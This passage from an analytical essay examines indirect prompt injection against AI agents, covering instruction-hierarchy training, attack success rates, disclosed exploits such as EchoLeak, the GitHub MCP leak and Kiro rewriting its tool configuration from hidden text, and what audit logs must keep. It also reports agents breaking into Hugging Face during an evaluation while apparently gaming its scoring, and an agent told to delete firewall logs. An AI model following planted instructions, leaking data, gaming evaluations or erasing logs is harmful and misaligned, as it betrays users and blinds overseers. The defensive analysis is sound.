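A lower-ranked instruction therefore counts only if it is compatible with every instruction above it. This rule can still let an indirect injection through. Suppose the clerk asks the agent to pay the morning's invoices, and an email contains an instruction to send a copy of the ledger to an outside address. The agent can do both, so the rule allows the email's instruction unless a higher one forbids it. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five ranks and also has the model follow compatible instructions at every rank, including tool output. OpenAI's Model Spec is stricter because it gives tool results no authority by default. Wallace and colleagues likewise trained their model to ignore any instruction it found while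 browsing.

During Guo and colleagues' training, a second model kept writing new attacks on GPT-5-Mini, and a short program checked whether each response obeyed the higher-ranked instruction. Afterwards, GPT-5-Mini's score on an internal test of agent injection rose from 44 per cent to 100. However, 127 paid human testers, who could revise their attacks after each failure, still succeeded on 12 per cent of tasks, down from 36 per cent before the training. The figure was 7 per cent when the model also checked its own responses. The tasks were mostly simple ones, such as keeping a password secret, so the results show how well the model follows the ranking when attacked, but not how often attacks would succeed against agents with access to a mailbox and a bank account.

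Training a model on more attack examples does not always make it better at resisting attacks. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands* (Zorz, 2026) reports an experiment in which researchers retrained a small model on one of two collections of successful attacks. The version trained on 7,132 attacks fell for attacks in as many as 19 of 40 difficult test tasks, compared with 11 for the version trained on 4,282. The larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of four such comparisons. The researchers suspect that it contained thousands of rewordings of a few tricks.

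Ye and colleagues would expect this. In their view, a model can resist an injection either because it recognises the text as tool output or because the request resembles an attack from its training, and only the first kind of resistance carries over to new attacks. They conclude that current defences rely on the second. In a third approach, the researchers in Zorz's report rewarded their attack tool for finding new techniques and trained the agent to check whether each action served the user's request before taking it. Standard attacks then succeeded less than 0.5 per cent of the time on average, and attackers who kept rewriting their text for about 250 tries succeeded on up to 10 per cent of the 40 difficult tasks. This check should catch an email that asks for the ledger, but it is less likely to catch false bank details on a real invoice, because the user wants that invoice paid.

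Developers can also improve how well a model ranks instructions without retraining it. In *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) adjusted models' internal numerical values while they ran to give higher-ranked text more influence. On tests of conflicting instructions, the share of responses that obeyed the higher-ranked instruction rose from under 18 per cent to as much as 92 per cent. A real agent may need finer distinctions than these tests cover, since it might trust one supplier more than another. Current models learn fewer than five fixed ranks, according to *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, and it is unclear whether they can handle many more.

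### What each side has to show

The two sides agree more than the titles of their articles suggest. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI has written that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and OpenAI too wants to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. But it says that most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because safety training leads the model to refuse, and it expects a maximally intelligent model to resist social engineering better than a person would. The two sides still disagree about how much an operator can safely entrust to a well-trained model.

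Relying on training is justified only if the agent remains useful and rarely follows injected instructions, even when attackers adapt, keep trying and use techniques that were not in the training data. A low failure rate may still be too high. If each hostile email has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of redirecting the agent, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one of a thousand such emails will succeed.

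The lack of a boundary alone doesn't establish how often a model will fail, so David C's side has to show more. A human clerk has no such boundary either, and companies let clerks pay invoices. The Decoder calls OpenAI's comparison with scams on people misleading, and there is at least one important difference. An injection that works on one copy of a model may work for every company that uses it, while a pretext that fools one clerk may not fool the next. Even so, the case against relying on training depends on evidence that determined attackers still succeed too often, and what counts as too often varies with the task. David C advises that a language model may be the wrong choice where a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk. An operator might accept that risk for a £40 delivery charge and still refuse to let the agent change a supplier's bank details.

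## How often are agents redirected, in tests and in use?

The published evidence doesn't show how often agents in ordinary use obey instructions in a stranger's email, which an operator would want to know before letting an agent pay suppliers. Researchers have shown repeatedly that it can happen, security companies have counted instructions planted on web pages, and developers have measured how often models follow planted instructions in tests. Calculating a rate for ordinary use would also require counting how often deployed agents read hostile text and how often they then followed its instructions. None of the field reports discussed below contains either count.

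### Demonstrations from 2025

In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their company's mail and documents. Aim named it EchoLeak, and the public register of software flaws lists it as CVE-2025-32711. An outsider sent an employee an email containing instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot retrieved the email together with internal material and put some of that material into the address of an image in its answer. The employee's software then requested the image, which delivered the material to the outsider's server without the employee having to click anything.

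This was possible because Copilot could read whatever the employee could read, and because the software would load an image from an address that Copilot had written. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said it had affected no customers.

A month earlier, Invariant Labs had demonstrated an attack on agents that use GitHub, a service for storing and sharing code, through its MCP server. The user asked an agent to look through the reports on a public project, where anyone can post one. Following instructions in one report, the agent opened the user's private projects and published details from them in a proposed change to the public one. The agent's access token covered both kinds of project, so every call passed the permission check. The GitHub server was working as designed, so there was nothing in it to patch. Invariant advised operators to limit an agent to one project per session.

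Invariant also built the WhatsApp demonstration described earlier. The malicious server had no direct access to WhatsApp and relied on the permission the user had given the trusted server. Fixing WhatsApp would not have helped, because the weakness was in a client that accepted a changed tool description without asking the user again.

### Attacks published in July 2026

*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within about ten days in July 2026. In the first case, Manifold Security found that another extension in the same browser could make Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, start a task that reads the user's Gmail, latest Google document or calendar. A click on a particular element of Anthropic's website starts one of nine preset tasks, and the assistant didn't check whether a person had made the click.

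The user had already signed in to the accounts, so the assistant had all the access it needed. By default, the user must still approve the task in a box that the assistant shows. If the user has turned on "Act without asking", the task runs silently. Manifold rated the flaw's severity 7.7 out of 10 when approval is required and 9.6 when it is not. The Hacker News (2026) unpacked the version that Anthropic released on 7 July and found the check still missing, eight versions after Manifold had reported the flaw. There was no patch as of 14 July.

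Manifold classes this as indirect prompt injection, but the label fits poorly. In May, after an earlier flaw, Anthropic had stopped outside callers from supplying their own text, so the assistant was following Anthropic's own instructions. The attacker forged the user's consent, which makes the assistant a confused deputy. A model that ranked its instructions perfectly would have been just as exposed. Manifold also demonstrated only that it could start the task, not that it could get the user's mail to an attacker.

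Adversa AI's *Top Agentic AI security resources* (2026), a monthly list from a security company, describes several more attacks from July. In one, a victim clicked a link that silently created an agent in ChatGPT's tool for building agents. The agent inherited the victim's connections to other services, with approvals turned off, and checked the attacker's inbox every five minutes. In another, a researcher got Claude to leak what it remembered about a user, without using an MCP server or running any code. Claude spelled out the details letter by letter through the links it opened on web pages.

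The clearest case of planted text involved Kiro, a coding agent from Amazon's cloud business, AWS. Kiro read a web page with hidden text in letters one pixel high, then rewrote the file that lists its MCP servers. Kiro had permission to edit this file, which determined what tools it could use. It then started a server that the attacker controlled, with the developer's privileges. AWS fixed the flaw, which was numbered CVE-2026-10591 on 22 July, in version 0.11.130. A review of seven escapes from sandboxes (closed-off areas meant to contain a program) found a similar pattern in other coding agents, which usually wrote files that trusted software outside the sandbox later ran, rather than breaking out directly.

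That month's attacks did not all enter through content the agent read, although Adversa AI wrote that the entry point "was the same every time." The attack on Claude for Chrome worked through a forged click, and the one on ChatGPT through a flaw in how a website handled a link. Both are familiar problems in ordinary web security. The attacks all made use of the agent's authority. An auditor who searched the context window for suspicious text would have found nothing in the Claude for Chrome case.

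Some attacks work on several products. The security company LayerX tested AI browsers with a web page that led them to act as if they were playing a game. Six of them, including ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity Comet and the Claude extension, sent the user's credentials to the attacker. PointGuard AI's *BioShocking Tricks AI Browsers Into Handing Over User Passwords* reports that OpenAI fixed Atlas, that Anthropic's patch reportedly failed, and that Perplexity declined to act. Three smaller companies didn't reply.

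In August, the security company Zenity used an email to make Claude in Chrome extract Gmail data and share the user's Google Drive. It also used a calendar invitation to make Comet reach local files and a password manager. CTech notes that Zenity had announced a $125 million funding round the same week. Companies that sell protection for agents produced most of these demonstrations, which is a reason to be cautious about how they characterize the attacks but not much reason to doubt that the attacks worked. AWS, Microsoft and OpenAI issued fixes.

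A demonstration needs only one successful attempt. It shows that a particular version of a product was vulnerable to an attack, but usually doesn't include how many attempts failed first.

### Evidence of criminal use

Criminals have started to plant instructions for agents. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a website that posed as software documentation. Its owner had manipulated search results so that a coding agent looking for help would be likely to find it. Text hidden from human visitors said that buying a $3 licence would fix an error, and gave a card payment link and a cryptocurrency address. Zscaler traced the site to a GitHub account with ten projects, each linked to a similar site.

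It is much less clear whether any agent paid. The cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but SC Media reports that none of the payments matched the small amount the site requested. Zscaler thinks the owner may have used the wallet in earlier attacks. Even a payment of the requested amount could have come from a person, since the page offered the same licence to human developers. Zscaler's Amit Banker told SC Media that the price may have been set low to stay within the spending limits that operators set for agents. If so, limiting the size of each payment would do little to prevent this kind of fraud.

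*Fooling AI Agents*, by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a case from December 2025. A page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount and fake customer comments also contained hidden text telling AI systems that check advertisements to approve it. The seller clearly meant to deceive such a system, but Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which hidden text has deceived an ad checker in actual use.

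Proofpoint, another security company, has seen criminals on closed forums develop injection tools and advertise subscriptions to them, according to Tarre (2026), in *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools*. The advertisements show that sellers expect customers, but they are weak evidence that the tools work, because criminals also sell each other products that don't work.

In the best-known agent incident of July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation and caused real damage. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. This count excludes the incident because no outsider's text appears to have directed the agents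 to Hugging Face.

### Counting planted instructions

Google ran the largest public search for planted instructions, using Common Crawl, an archive that takes a monthly snapshot of two to three billion web pages. The researchers searched for phrases typical of injections, used Google's Gemini model to assess the intent of each suspicious passage and whether it fitted the rest of the page, and had people check the results. Detections in the malicious category rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026.

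That figure is often repeated without its context. Google gives no absolute numbers, so the rise could be from 100 pages to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. The archive also leaves out most social media. Much of what the researchers found was harmless, such as pranks that change an assistant's tone or requests to include useful context in a summary. Other site owners wanted assistants to recommend their business or stay off their site. One page lured agents to another page that never finished loading.

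Only a small number of injections tried to steal data. Some tried to delete files on the reader's machine, though Google considers the example it shows unlikely to succeed. Most of these looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners, and Google saw no significant use of the advanced techniques researchers published in 2025. It still expects attacks to become more numerous and more sophisticated.

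Sewani, who works for the security company Forcepoint, takes a more pessimistic view of similar material. *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten live websites with instructions for AI systems. One page had instructions to transfer $5,000 through PayPal, another to donate through a payment link, and a third to delete files. Sewani concludes that shared wording across sites points to organised tooling rather than isolated experiments.

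Several of the ten don't look much like organised crime. One asks for a poem about corn. Another credits the site's author, offers consulting and adds the word "cows" repeatedly. A third tells the model not to reveal "the flag", which is what players of hacking competitions call the hidden prize. Sewani calls the PayPal page "a weaponized payload", and it may well be one. The post describes a sequence that ends with an agent acting, but it provides evidence only for the text on the page and doesn't show any agent sending the money.

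Google and Forcepoint reported finding text planted for agents to read. Some readers treated this as evidence that the attacks had reached agents. Freestone (2026), an executive at a company that sells data controls, wrote in *Indirect Prompt Injection Is Now a Real-World AI Security Threat* that the two companies had reported attacks "being executed against production AI systems".

Searching for known phrases also biases the results. It picks up security articles that quote the phrases, which is why Google needed two further stages of checking. Unit 42 put a notice at the top of its article asking AI agents to treat the examples as educational and not follow them, which is itself a harmless instruction to agents in web content. A phrase search also misses injections that read like normal business correspondence. OpenAI reports that the most effective attacks increasingly look like that,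 so the searches probably count clumsy attacks best. An email asking the invoice agent to use a new bank account might contain none of the phrases, and it would not be on the public web.

Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) counts the prompts that its systems observe, which is closer to actual use. Detections of long malicious prompts rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1 per cent of all observed prompts, which implies about 0.2 per cent in March. The link to indirect injection is inferred from length, because Check Point's researchers consider long prompts more typical of attacks that arrive through content. But a user can also paste in a long attack. A change in the detector or in the mix of customers could explain part of the rise, and the figure doesn't show what the models did with the prompts.

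| Source | What it counted | Result | Evidence that an agent obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Malicious instructions in an archive of public web pages | Up 32 per cent in three months | None |
| Sewani | Live websites with instructions for AI systems | Ten described | None |
| Zscaler | Campaigns aimed at agents | Two described | Only in its own sandbox |
| Check Point Research | Long malicious prompts among those observed | Up about fivefold, to nearly 1 per cent | None |

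The lack of confirmed victims is only mildly reassuring. An agent that sends a file to the wrong person does so with valid permissions and a correctly formed call, so the operator may never find out. Companies that do find out have little reason to disclose it. Unit 42 grades attacks by the attacker's intent rather than the outcome, because defenders can seldom see which attacks succeeded.

### What an attack success rate measures

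Tests avoid this problem, because the researchers know which text they planted and can see what the agent did next. The usual result is an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that make the agent take the attacker's intended action:

attack success rate = successful attempts ÷ all attempts.

The reported rate depends heavily on what researchers count as an attempt and as a success. Gibney's *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* reports a rate of 100 per cent. Gibney tested a single email summariser without any safeguards and fixed the criteria for success in advance. The result shows that an unprotected system can fail every time. It can't be compared with a test of a protected agent, and hijacking a program that only writes summaries does less harm than hijacking one that makes payments.

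Zscaler tested its fake documentation site on 26 models. Each ran an agent that could browse the web and make payments, in a sandbox with no real money and no spending limit. Four paid: two of Meta's Llama models and Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. That is 15 per cent of the models, not of attempts. Agents vary a lot when they repeat a task, so a model that did not pay on one run might have paid on the next.

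Zscaler's second test is more informative because it varied the information available to the model. The company had found a site impersonating DeBank, a cryptocurrency portfolio tracker, with hidden instructions for AI systems to treat it as the official one. When the agent also had the real site to compare, none of the 26 models accepted the fake. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 accepted it when the agent had other web pages but not the real site, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when the agent had only the fake. Zscaler counts these together as two failures among 26 models, though each occurred under a different condition. A trusted reference removed the error entirely, which is useful for operators. The equivalent check for the invoice agent would be to compare the bank details in an email with those in the ledger.

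In InjecAgent, a set of tests from 2024, attacks redirected an agent running on GPT-4 in 24 per cent of cases, and in 47 per cent when the researchers strengthened them, as Freestone recounts. AgentDojo, a benchmark from the same year, tested agents in a simulated office, bank, travel agency and messaging service. It had 97 ordinary tasks and 629 test cases that paired a task with a planted instruction. Attacks succeeded against the best agents in fewer than 25 per cent of cases, and in about 8 per cent when a separate detector screened the text.

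AgentDojo also recorded whether the agent finished the user's task. This check is essential because an agent that refuses to open any email has an attack success rate of zero without completing any email task. The US and UK AI safety institutes used the benchmark, and researchers still do, but its 2024 figures are for models that operators have since replaced.

In August 2025, Anthropic published test results for a real product, its new browser assistant Claude for Chrome. In 123 test cases where the assistant acted without asking the user, attacks succeeded 23.6 per cent of the time at first and 11.2 per cent after Anthropic added safeguards. Willison (2025) called the lower figure "a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that anyone should release such a tool without complete protection. Few security measures meet that standard. But a browser assistant signed in to someone's mail and bank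 reads many pages, and at an 11 per cent success rate even a handful of hostile ones would be a serious problem.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks

In a fixed test, researchers write the attacks beforehand and use the same ones on every model. This makes models easy to compare, and a developer can rerun the test after each update. But a developer can also train a model on attacks much like those in the test, and the model's score then improves faster than its resistance to new attacks.

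An adaptive attacker revises the attack text after seeing how the agent responded. Tests with fixed attacks and tests with adaptive attackers can give very different results for the same system. OpenAI's hierarchy-trained GPT-5-Mini and the agent in Zorz's report, both described earlier, resisted almost all fixed attacks but were redirected more often by attackers who could revise their text. The tasks also differed in both cases, so the type of attacker may not explain all of the difference. Anyone quoting a rate below 1 per cent should say which kind of attacker it refers to.

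Adaptive tests are harder to interpret when several things change at once. If one model faces a cleverer attacker, has more tools and receives a vaguer request than another, any of these could explain the difference in their scores. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) proposes a method based on a study of 14 models, in which the attacks adapt and each variable is isolated. Zscaler's DeBank test is a small example of why isolation helps, because whether the same page fooled a model depended only on what else the model had to read.

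Measured rates also go out of date quickly. Developers update models and attackers invent techniques, so a figure from last spring may now be too high or too low. In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) likewise argues that defenders can't solve injection once and move on.

### One attempt and a hundred

Most headline figures describe a single attempt, while an attacker can usually make many. If each attempt has a probability *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

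1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. The previous section's example of a thousand emails with a one-in-a-thousand chance each gives the same answer, because the chance is close to 63 per cent whenever the attacker makes enough attempts to expect one success on average. If the success rate is cut to a tenth, the attacker can keep the same chance by sending ten times as many emails, which costs very little.

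Real attempts are often not independent, so measured success rates can differ from the formula's predictions. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it published a comparison by the security company Gray Swan. Using only strong prompt injection attacks, Gray Swan measured how often an attacker succeeded within 1, 10 and 100 attempts. The table compares these results with the formula's predictions, which are based on the single-attempt rate.

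| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts, predicted | 10 attempts, measured | 100 attempts, predicted | 100 attempts, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 38% | 33.6% | 99% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 12.6% | 74% | 58.2% | over 99.9% | 87.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% | 74% | 60.7% | over 99.9% | 92.0% |

All three companies have since released newer models, so the numbers are out of date, but the pattern will probably last longer. Repeated attempts raised the failure rate of the best of these models from about one in twenty to nearly two in three. The measured rates are still well below the predictions, most likely because the average covers tasks that differ widely in difficulty. Almost any attack succeeds on some tasks, while all hundred attempts fail on others, so after the early successes the attacker is left with the hard ones.

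An operator's risk depends on whether repeated attacks tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose an attacker sends the invoice agent 100 copies of one email. If the model has an independent 1 per cent chance of obeying each copy, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one works. At the other extreme, suppose the wording decides everything, and one wording in a hundred always works while the rest never do. There is then a 99 per cent chance that no copy works and a 1 per cent chance that all 100 do. The expected number of bad payments is one in both cases, but the second operator is more likely both to lose nothing and to suffer a very large loss.

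An attacker facing the second kind of model would vary the wording, and with 100 wordings chosen at random the chance of success returns to 63 per cent. An attacker who learns from each failure can do better, because later attempts are more likely to work than early ones. The operator can reduce the attacker's chances by noticing the first few attempts and blocking the sender.

The number of injection attempts an agent faces depends mostly on where it gets its text. If Google's account of the web is right, an agent that reads timetables and news sites may go months without meeting a serious injection. The invoice agent is more exposed because its address is published, and anyone can send it a hundred emails in an afternoon.

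## Why are ordinary logs not enough?

Suppose the invoice agent pays £1,840 into the wrong bank account. Three weeks later the real supplier asks where its money is, and an auditor opens the payment system's log.

| Time | Account | Function | Supplier | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.14 | invoice-agent | pay_supplier | 4471 | £1,840 | Success |
| 10.16 | invoice-agent | pay_supplier | 2093 | £1,615 | Success |

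Before the 10.14 payment, the agent had read an email with false bank details and copied them into the ledger. The 10.16 payment followed a genuine invoice. A conventional application log records the account, the function, the time and whether the call succeeded, and the two payments look alike on all of these. The ledger may have its own log of the change to the bank details, but that entry looks routine too, because suppliers do change banks.

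This log would be nearly enough for a fixed integration, because an auditor could work out from the code why the program paid. But the agent's decision depended on the text in its context window, which the log doesn't contain.

The procurement scenario described earlier, in which an attacker's actions look legitimate in the audit logs, depends on the same weakness. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies add that other agents have come to trust the procurement agent, that the altered contracts and payments set off no alerts, and that the log entries delay detection. When an account belongs to one person, its name in a log usually indicates who wanted the action, but an agent's account name is the same whether it acts for a clerk or a stranger.

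### The missing text

Many logging tools don't record what the model read unless a developer asks for it. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does as it runs. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, which are still in development, require the type of operation and the provider's name, and recommend recording the number of tokens. The messages sent to the model, its replies, the operator's instructions and the list of tools are optional, and OpenTelemetry advises against recording the list of tools by default because it can be large. An operator who keeps the defaults could see that the model read 50,000 tokens at 10.13 but could not see the text itself.

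Microsoft's audit log for Copilot goes further, recording who used the assistant, when and where, with references to the files, emails and sites it accessed. In August 2025, Microsoft 365 for IT Pros (2025) confirmed that Microsoft had closed a gap in these records, which now list the files Copilot reviewed even if the user asks it not to link to them. CIAOPS's *Copilot audit logs in Purview* (2026) points out that the audit entry still omits the wording of the conversation. For Security Copilot, a separate product, Microsoft provides prompts and responses through a tool other than the audit log.

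Other products keep much more. AI SDK, a kit for building AI applications, records inputs and outputs unless the developer turns this off. *The Hidden Footprint* (Yu, Gui and colleagues, 2026) examines eight agent frameworks, each set up to save sessions as its documentation describes. Six kept enough to reconstruct the conversation behind each model call, one kept data without separating the calls, and one kept nothing. Three of the six left out the operator's instructions, which stayed in the application's code, so an auditor would need the version of the code that was running at the time to recover them.

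A fairly detailed log can still miss the important event. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) describes a case in which GPT-Researcher, an agent that researches a topic and writes a report, produced a report containing false information. The log held the user's task, the research plan, links to web pages and requests to the model. This was enough for an analyst to rule out that the model had invented the information or that a web page had been manipulated. The remaining explanation was a poisoned file in the agent's document collection, but the log didn't record the function calls that had loaded the files. The code contained 1,895 calls that might have brought in outside content, and the log narrowed them only to 1,518, which would have taken hours to check by hand.

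Cai and colleagues built a tool that found the right call in all eight incidents they studied. The tool works on applications whose developers fixed the workflow in advance, but not on agents that choose their own steps. Ordinary logs lack detail, they write, because developers don't foresee which calls an attack will make important, and because operators turn off complete logging to reduce overhead or protect privacy.

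### Rerunning the agent

An auditor may try to fill the gaps by giving the agent the same email again and watching what it does. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) explains that this requires the exact state from which the agent made its choice, including the operator's instructions, the tool descriptions and every earlier message. The auditor cannot rerun the choice if the logs omit this text.

Even with a complete record of a run, the model may act differently when the run is replayed. Developers can set a model's "temperature" to zero so that it always picks the most probable next token, but some current models don't accept a temperature setting, and hosted models vary even at zero. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order can change with the number of customer requests the provider processes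 together. In Shah's tests, a model running locally on one request at a time, with its random choices fixed, replayed exactly. An operator that runs its own model therefore has a better chance of reproducing a run than one that rents a model over the internet.

Runs also tend to diverge early. In Yagubyan's repeated runs, 60 per cent of first divergences came within the first two steps. Those runs used a temperature of 1, the usual default, so they reflect ordinary use and don't measure how closely a careful replay could match the original.

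A rerun that goes well is weak evidence that the email was harmless. If a hostile email redirects the agent one time in twenty, and the runs are independent, the chance that ten reruns all go well is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. More reruns would help, but the auditor can't use the live payment system without risking another bad payment. Shah's demonstrations use simulated tools. A faithful simulation of a mailbox or ledger has to return what the real one returned during the original run, which is possible only if somebody kept those responses.

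### Records in other hands

Much of an agent's work happens in tools that the operator doesn't run. The agent's log may show that it sent an invoice to a currency converter and received a figure in pounds. If the converter also forwarded the invoice to someone else, only the converter's records would show it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that tools may operate outside the system's monitoring. A compromised agent could use such a tool to send data out unnoticed, and a faulty tool could leak data accidentally.

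The converter may have no useful records either. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) standard includes basic guidance on logging but leaves developers to decide what an audit would need. The NSA reports that many implementations "either omit logging entirely or record only minimal operational metadata", though it gives no count. It also found that many implementations don't authenticate their callers, and that the protocol doesn't define how to tie a session to an identity. Such a server could log every call it received without showing whose agent made it. The NSA wants operators to log every tool call with its exact parameters and the identities involved.

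Delegation also hides the origin of an action within the operator's own systems. Nian and colleagues describe an agent A that hands a task to agent B. Agent B uses a third-party add-on that calls an outside service and receives sensitive data. The log shows B's call but not that A started the task or that B chose the add-on while running. An auditor who sees only this log might restrict B and leave the source of the problem in place.

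The agencies' example of an accountability risk is a payment that several agents approve together. One plans, one retrieves information and one carries out the payment. If the payment is wrong, each agent's log may accurately record its own part, but the logs together don't show which agent or design choice caused the error. If the retrieving agent passed on a claim from a stranger's email, the paying agent's log would show only a message from a trusted agent.

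Records of the £1,840 payment could be split among five organisations. The email provider has the message, the model's provider may have the text the model processed, the operator has the agent's log, a tool supplier has records of some of the calls, and the bank has the transfer. They may label the same event differently and delete their records on different dates. Nian and colleagues expect this to be normal when several vendors are involved. People also copy an agent's output into reports, emails and ticketing systems, which removes the technical details that could link it to a run.

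### Pages that change

A link in a log doesn't preserve the page the agent read. An auditor who follows the link three weeks later sees the page as it is then, and an attacker has good reason to remove the instructions once they have worked. Tool descriptions can also change after approval, as in the WhatsApp demonstration. A copy saved at approval would look harmless, so the log would need to include the description the model received each time.

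The same problem affects internal files. A Copilot audit entry can identify a document that an employee has since edited. Some systems store a hash, which is a short fingerprint calculated from the text. The NSA recommends hashes of tool results where feasible. If the auditor still has a copy, a matching hash is strong evidence that it is unaltered. If the page has changed and no copy exists, the hash reveals the change, but the old text can't be recovered from it.

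### Two million tokens

One remedy is to save the whole context window every time the agent calls the model. If the invoice agent makes 40 model calls in one task, with an average of 50,000 tokens in the window, the saved windows total two million tokens. Most of this is repetition, because each window contains nearly everything from the one before.

If the window starts with *c* tokens, grows by *d* tokens between calls, and there are *n* calls, the two ways of storing it need:

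full copies: *nc* + *dn*(*n* − 1)/2

additions only: *c* + *d*(*n* − 1)

If an agent's context grows steadily from 10,000 tokens to 90,000 over 40 calls, it averages 50,000 tokens, so storing a full copy at each call takes two million tokens. Storing only the additions takes 90,000. If the task runs to 80 calls at the same rate of growth, full copies take about 7.3 million tokens and additions about 172,000.

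Real agents repeat at least as much text. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) collected about 4,300 sessions from 43 developers using the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. The models took in 54.9 billion tokens, of which 95.7 per cent were earlier text the provider had cached for reuse. At the median step, about 119,000 input tokens were reused and 875 were not. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (2026) found a similar share in other software-engineering work, where re-read text made up 94.75 per cent of all tokens and the models' output 0.36 per cent.

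The choice of software can affect the size of an agent's records more than the length of the task does. Yu and colleagues replayed the same run through seven frameworks and found a 6.7-fold difference in the size of the stored records. In another test, an agent read a two-kilobyte status file 200 times, and LangGraph, which saved the full history at every step, stored 323 megabytes. When the researchers stored each repeated block once and replaced the other copies with references, the frameworks' records shrank by a factor of between 4.8 and 32.7. The conversations could be reconstructed as well as before, so disk space is a poor reason for keeping no text.

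A log that stores only additions to the context window is incomplete, because software shortens windows that grow too long. In about one in ten of the sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected, the software replaced the earlier conversation with a summary, usually in the middle of a task. The log has to record removals and summaries as well, or an auditor could blame an agent's action on an email that was no longer in the window.

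Auditors must also find the relevant lines in the log. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that the record of a long task can exceed 100,000 tokens (about the length of a novel), most of them irrelevant to any particular failure. An auditor with several hundred payments to check will probably have another language model read the records.

In *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this on records of simulated bank transfers. The records included the tool calls, their results and the agent's own explanation, which cited its source by a label such as "in-3". In one version, the researchers withheld the table that matched the labels to documents. In 28 cases, the remaining records were not enough to identify the cited document. Anthropic's Sonnet model still named one in 26 of them, and 22 of its answers were right. Such guesses are hard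 to catch because an auditor who checked a sample would find most of them correct. Adding the table made the answers better supported. Real logs may also contain the injected instructions, which would expose the model reading them to untrusted content. This test didn't measure that risk.

### The cost of keeping everything

A complete log of what the invoice agent reads would copy much of the mailbox. Besides invoices, it might include job applications, a misaddressed sick note, and suppliers' bank details. Anyone with access to the log could read all of it, including material that their own account doesn't let them open. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners point out that agent systems already attract attackers because they gather prompts, company data and the secret keys for connected services in one place. A carelessly kept log creates another collection of sensitive data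 for attackers to target.

OpenTelemetry warns developers that recorded messages are likely to contain personal data, and lets their tools filter or shorten the text. Filtering can also destroy evidence. In the £1,840 case, the most useful item in the log is a bank account number, which a privacy filter might remove. Before publishing their coding sessions, Zhu and colleagues removed the raw messages and tool results and kept character counts and times. That was a sensible way to protect the developers, but an auditor with a similar log could tell how long the supplier's email was without being able to tell what it said.

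Deletion is difficult for a related reason. If a supplier asks the company to erase its data, deleting the original email leaves a copy in the agent's log. Storing repeated text only once makes this harder, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge, because several records may depend on the same block, and the company has to work out which ones still do before removing it.

Keeping logs for a limited time reduces the exposure, but some frauds take a long time to discover. Microsoft keeps Copilot audit logs for 180 days by default, depending on the customer's licence and settings. That is long enough if a supplier complains after three weeks, but not if an annual audit first finds the wrong payment eight months later. An operator could keep payment records for longer than records of harmless searches, but it would have to decide which searches were harmless before knowing what an investigation will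 need.

### Who can write to the log

The agencies give a hypothetical example of an agent that installs security updates and has broad permission to change files. A malicious insider asks it to patch every device and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it. The request in this example comes from a user, not from untrusted content, but an injected instruction could also make the agent clean up the logs, which would remove part of the evidence of the attack.

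The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners therefore advise operators to deny agents write access to logs and to require a person to approve any request to delete a log. If the model could write entries directly, a redirected agent could add a false one as easily as it could send a false email. Other software must therefore record the agent's actions. If the model reports that it checked the ledger, the report is worth keeping as a record of what the model wrote, but it can't replace the ledger's own record of the query.

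Even if the agent can't change the log, someone else might. Nian and colleagues point out that an ordinary database table is convenient for logging but weak as evidence, because someone can change an entry without leaving a trace. They cite Aegis, a program that sits between the model and its tools and records each call's arguments, output and approval decision in a form that reveals later changes. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds to a call, while a model typically takes between one and thirty seconds to respond. Its records identify the agent that made the call, but not the full chain of delegation behind it.

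## What must a record contain for an audit to reach a verdict?

An auditor investigating the £1,840 payment has to establish more than the fact that it went to the wrong account. The company will want to know whether the agent broke a rule, and who or what was responsible. Nian and colleagues start from that answer and work back to the evidence it requires. They write a verdict as five items:

V = (*s*, *c*, *ν*, *r*, *σ*)

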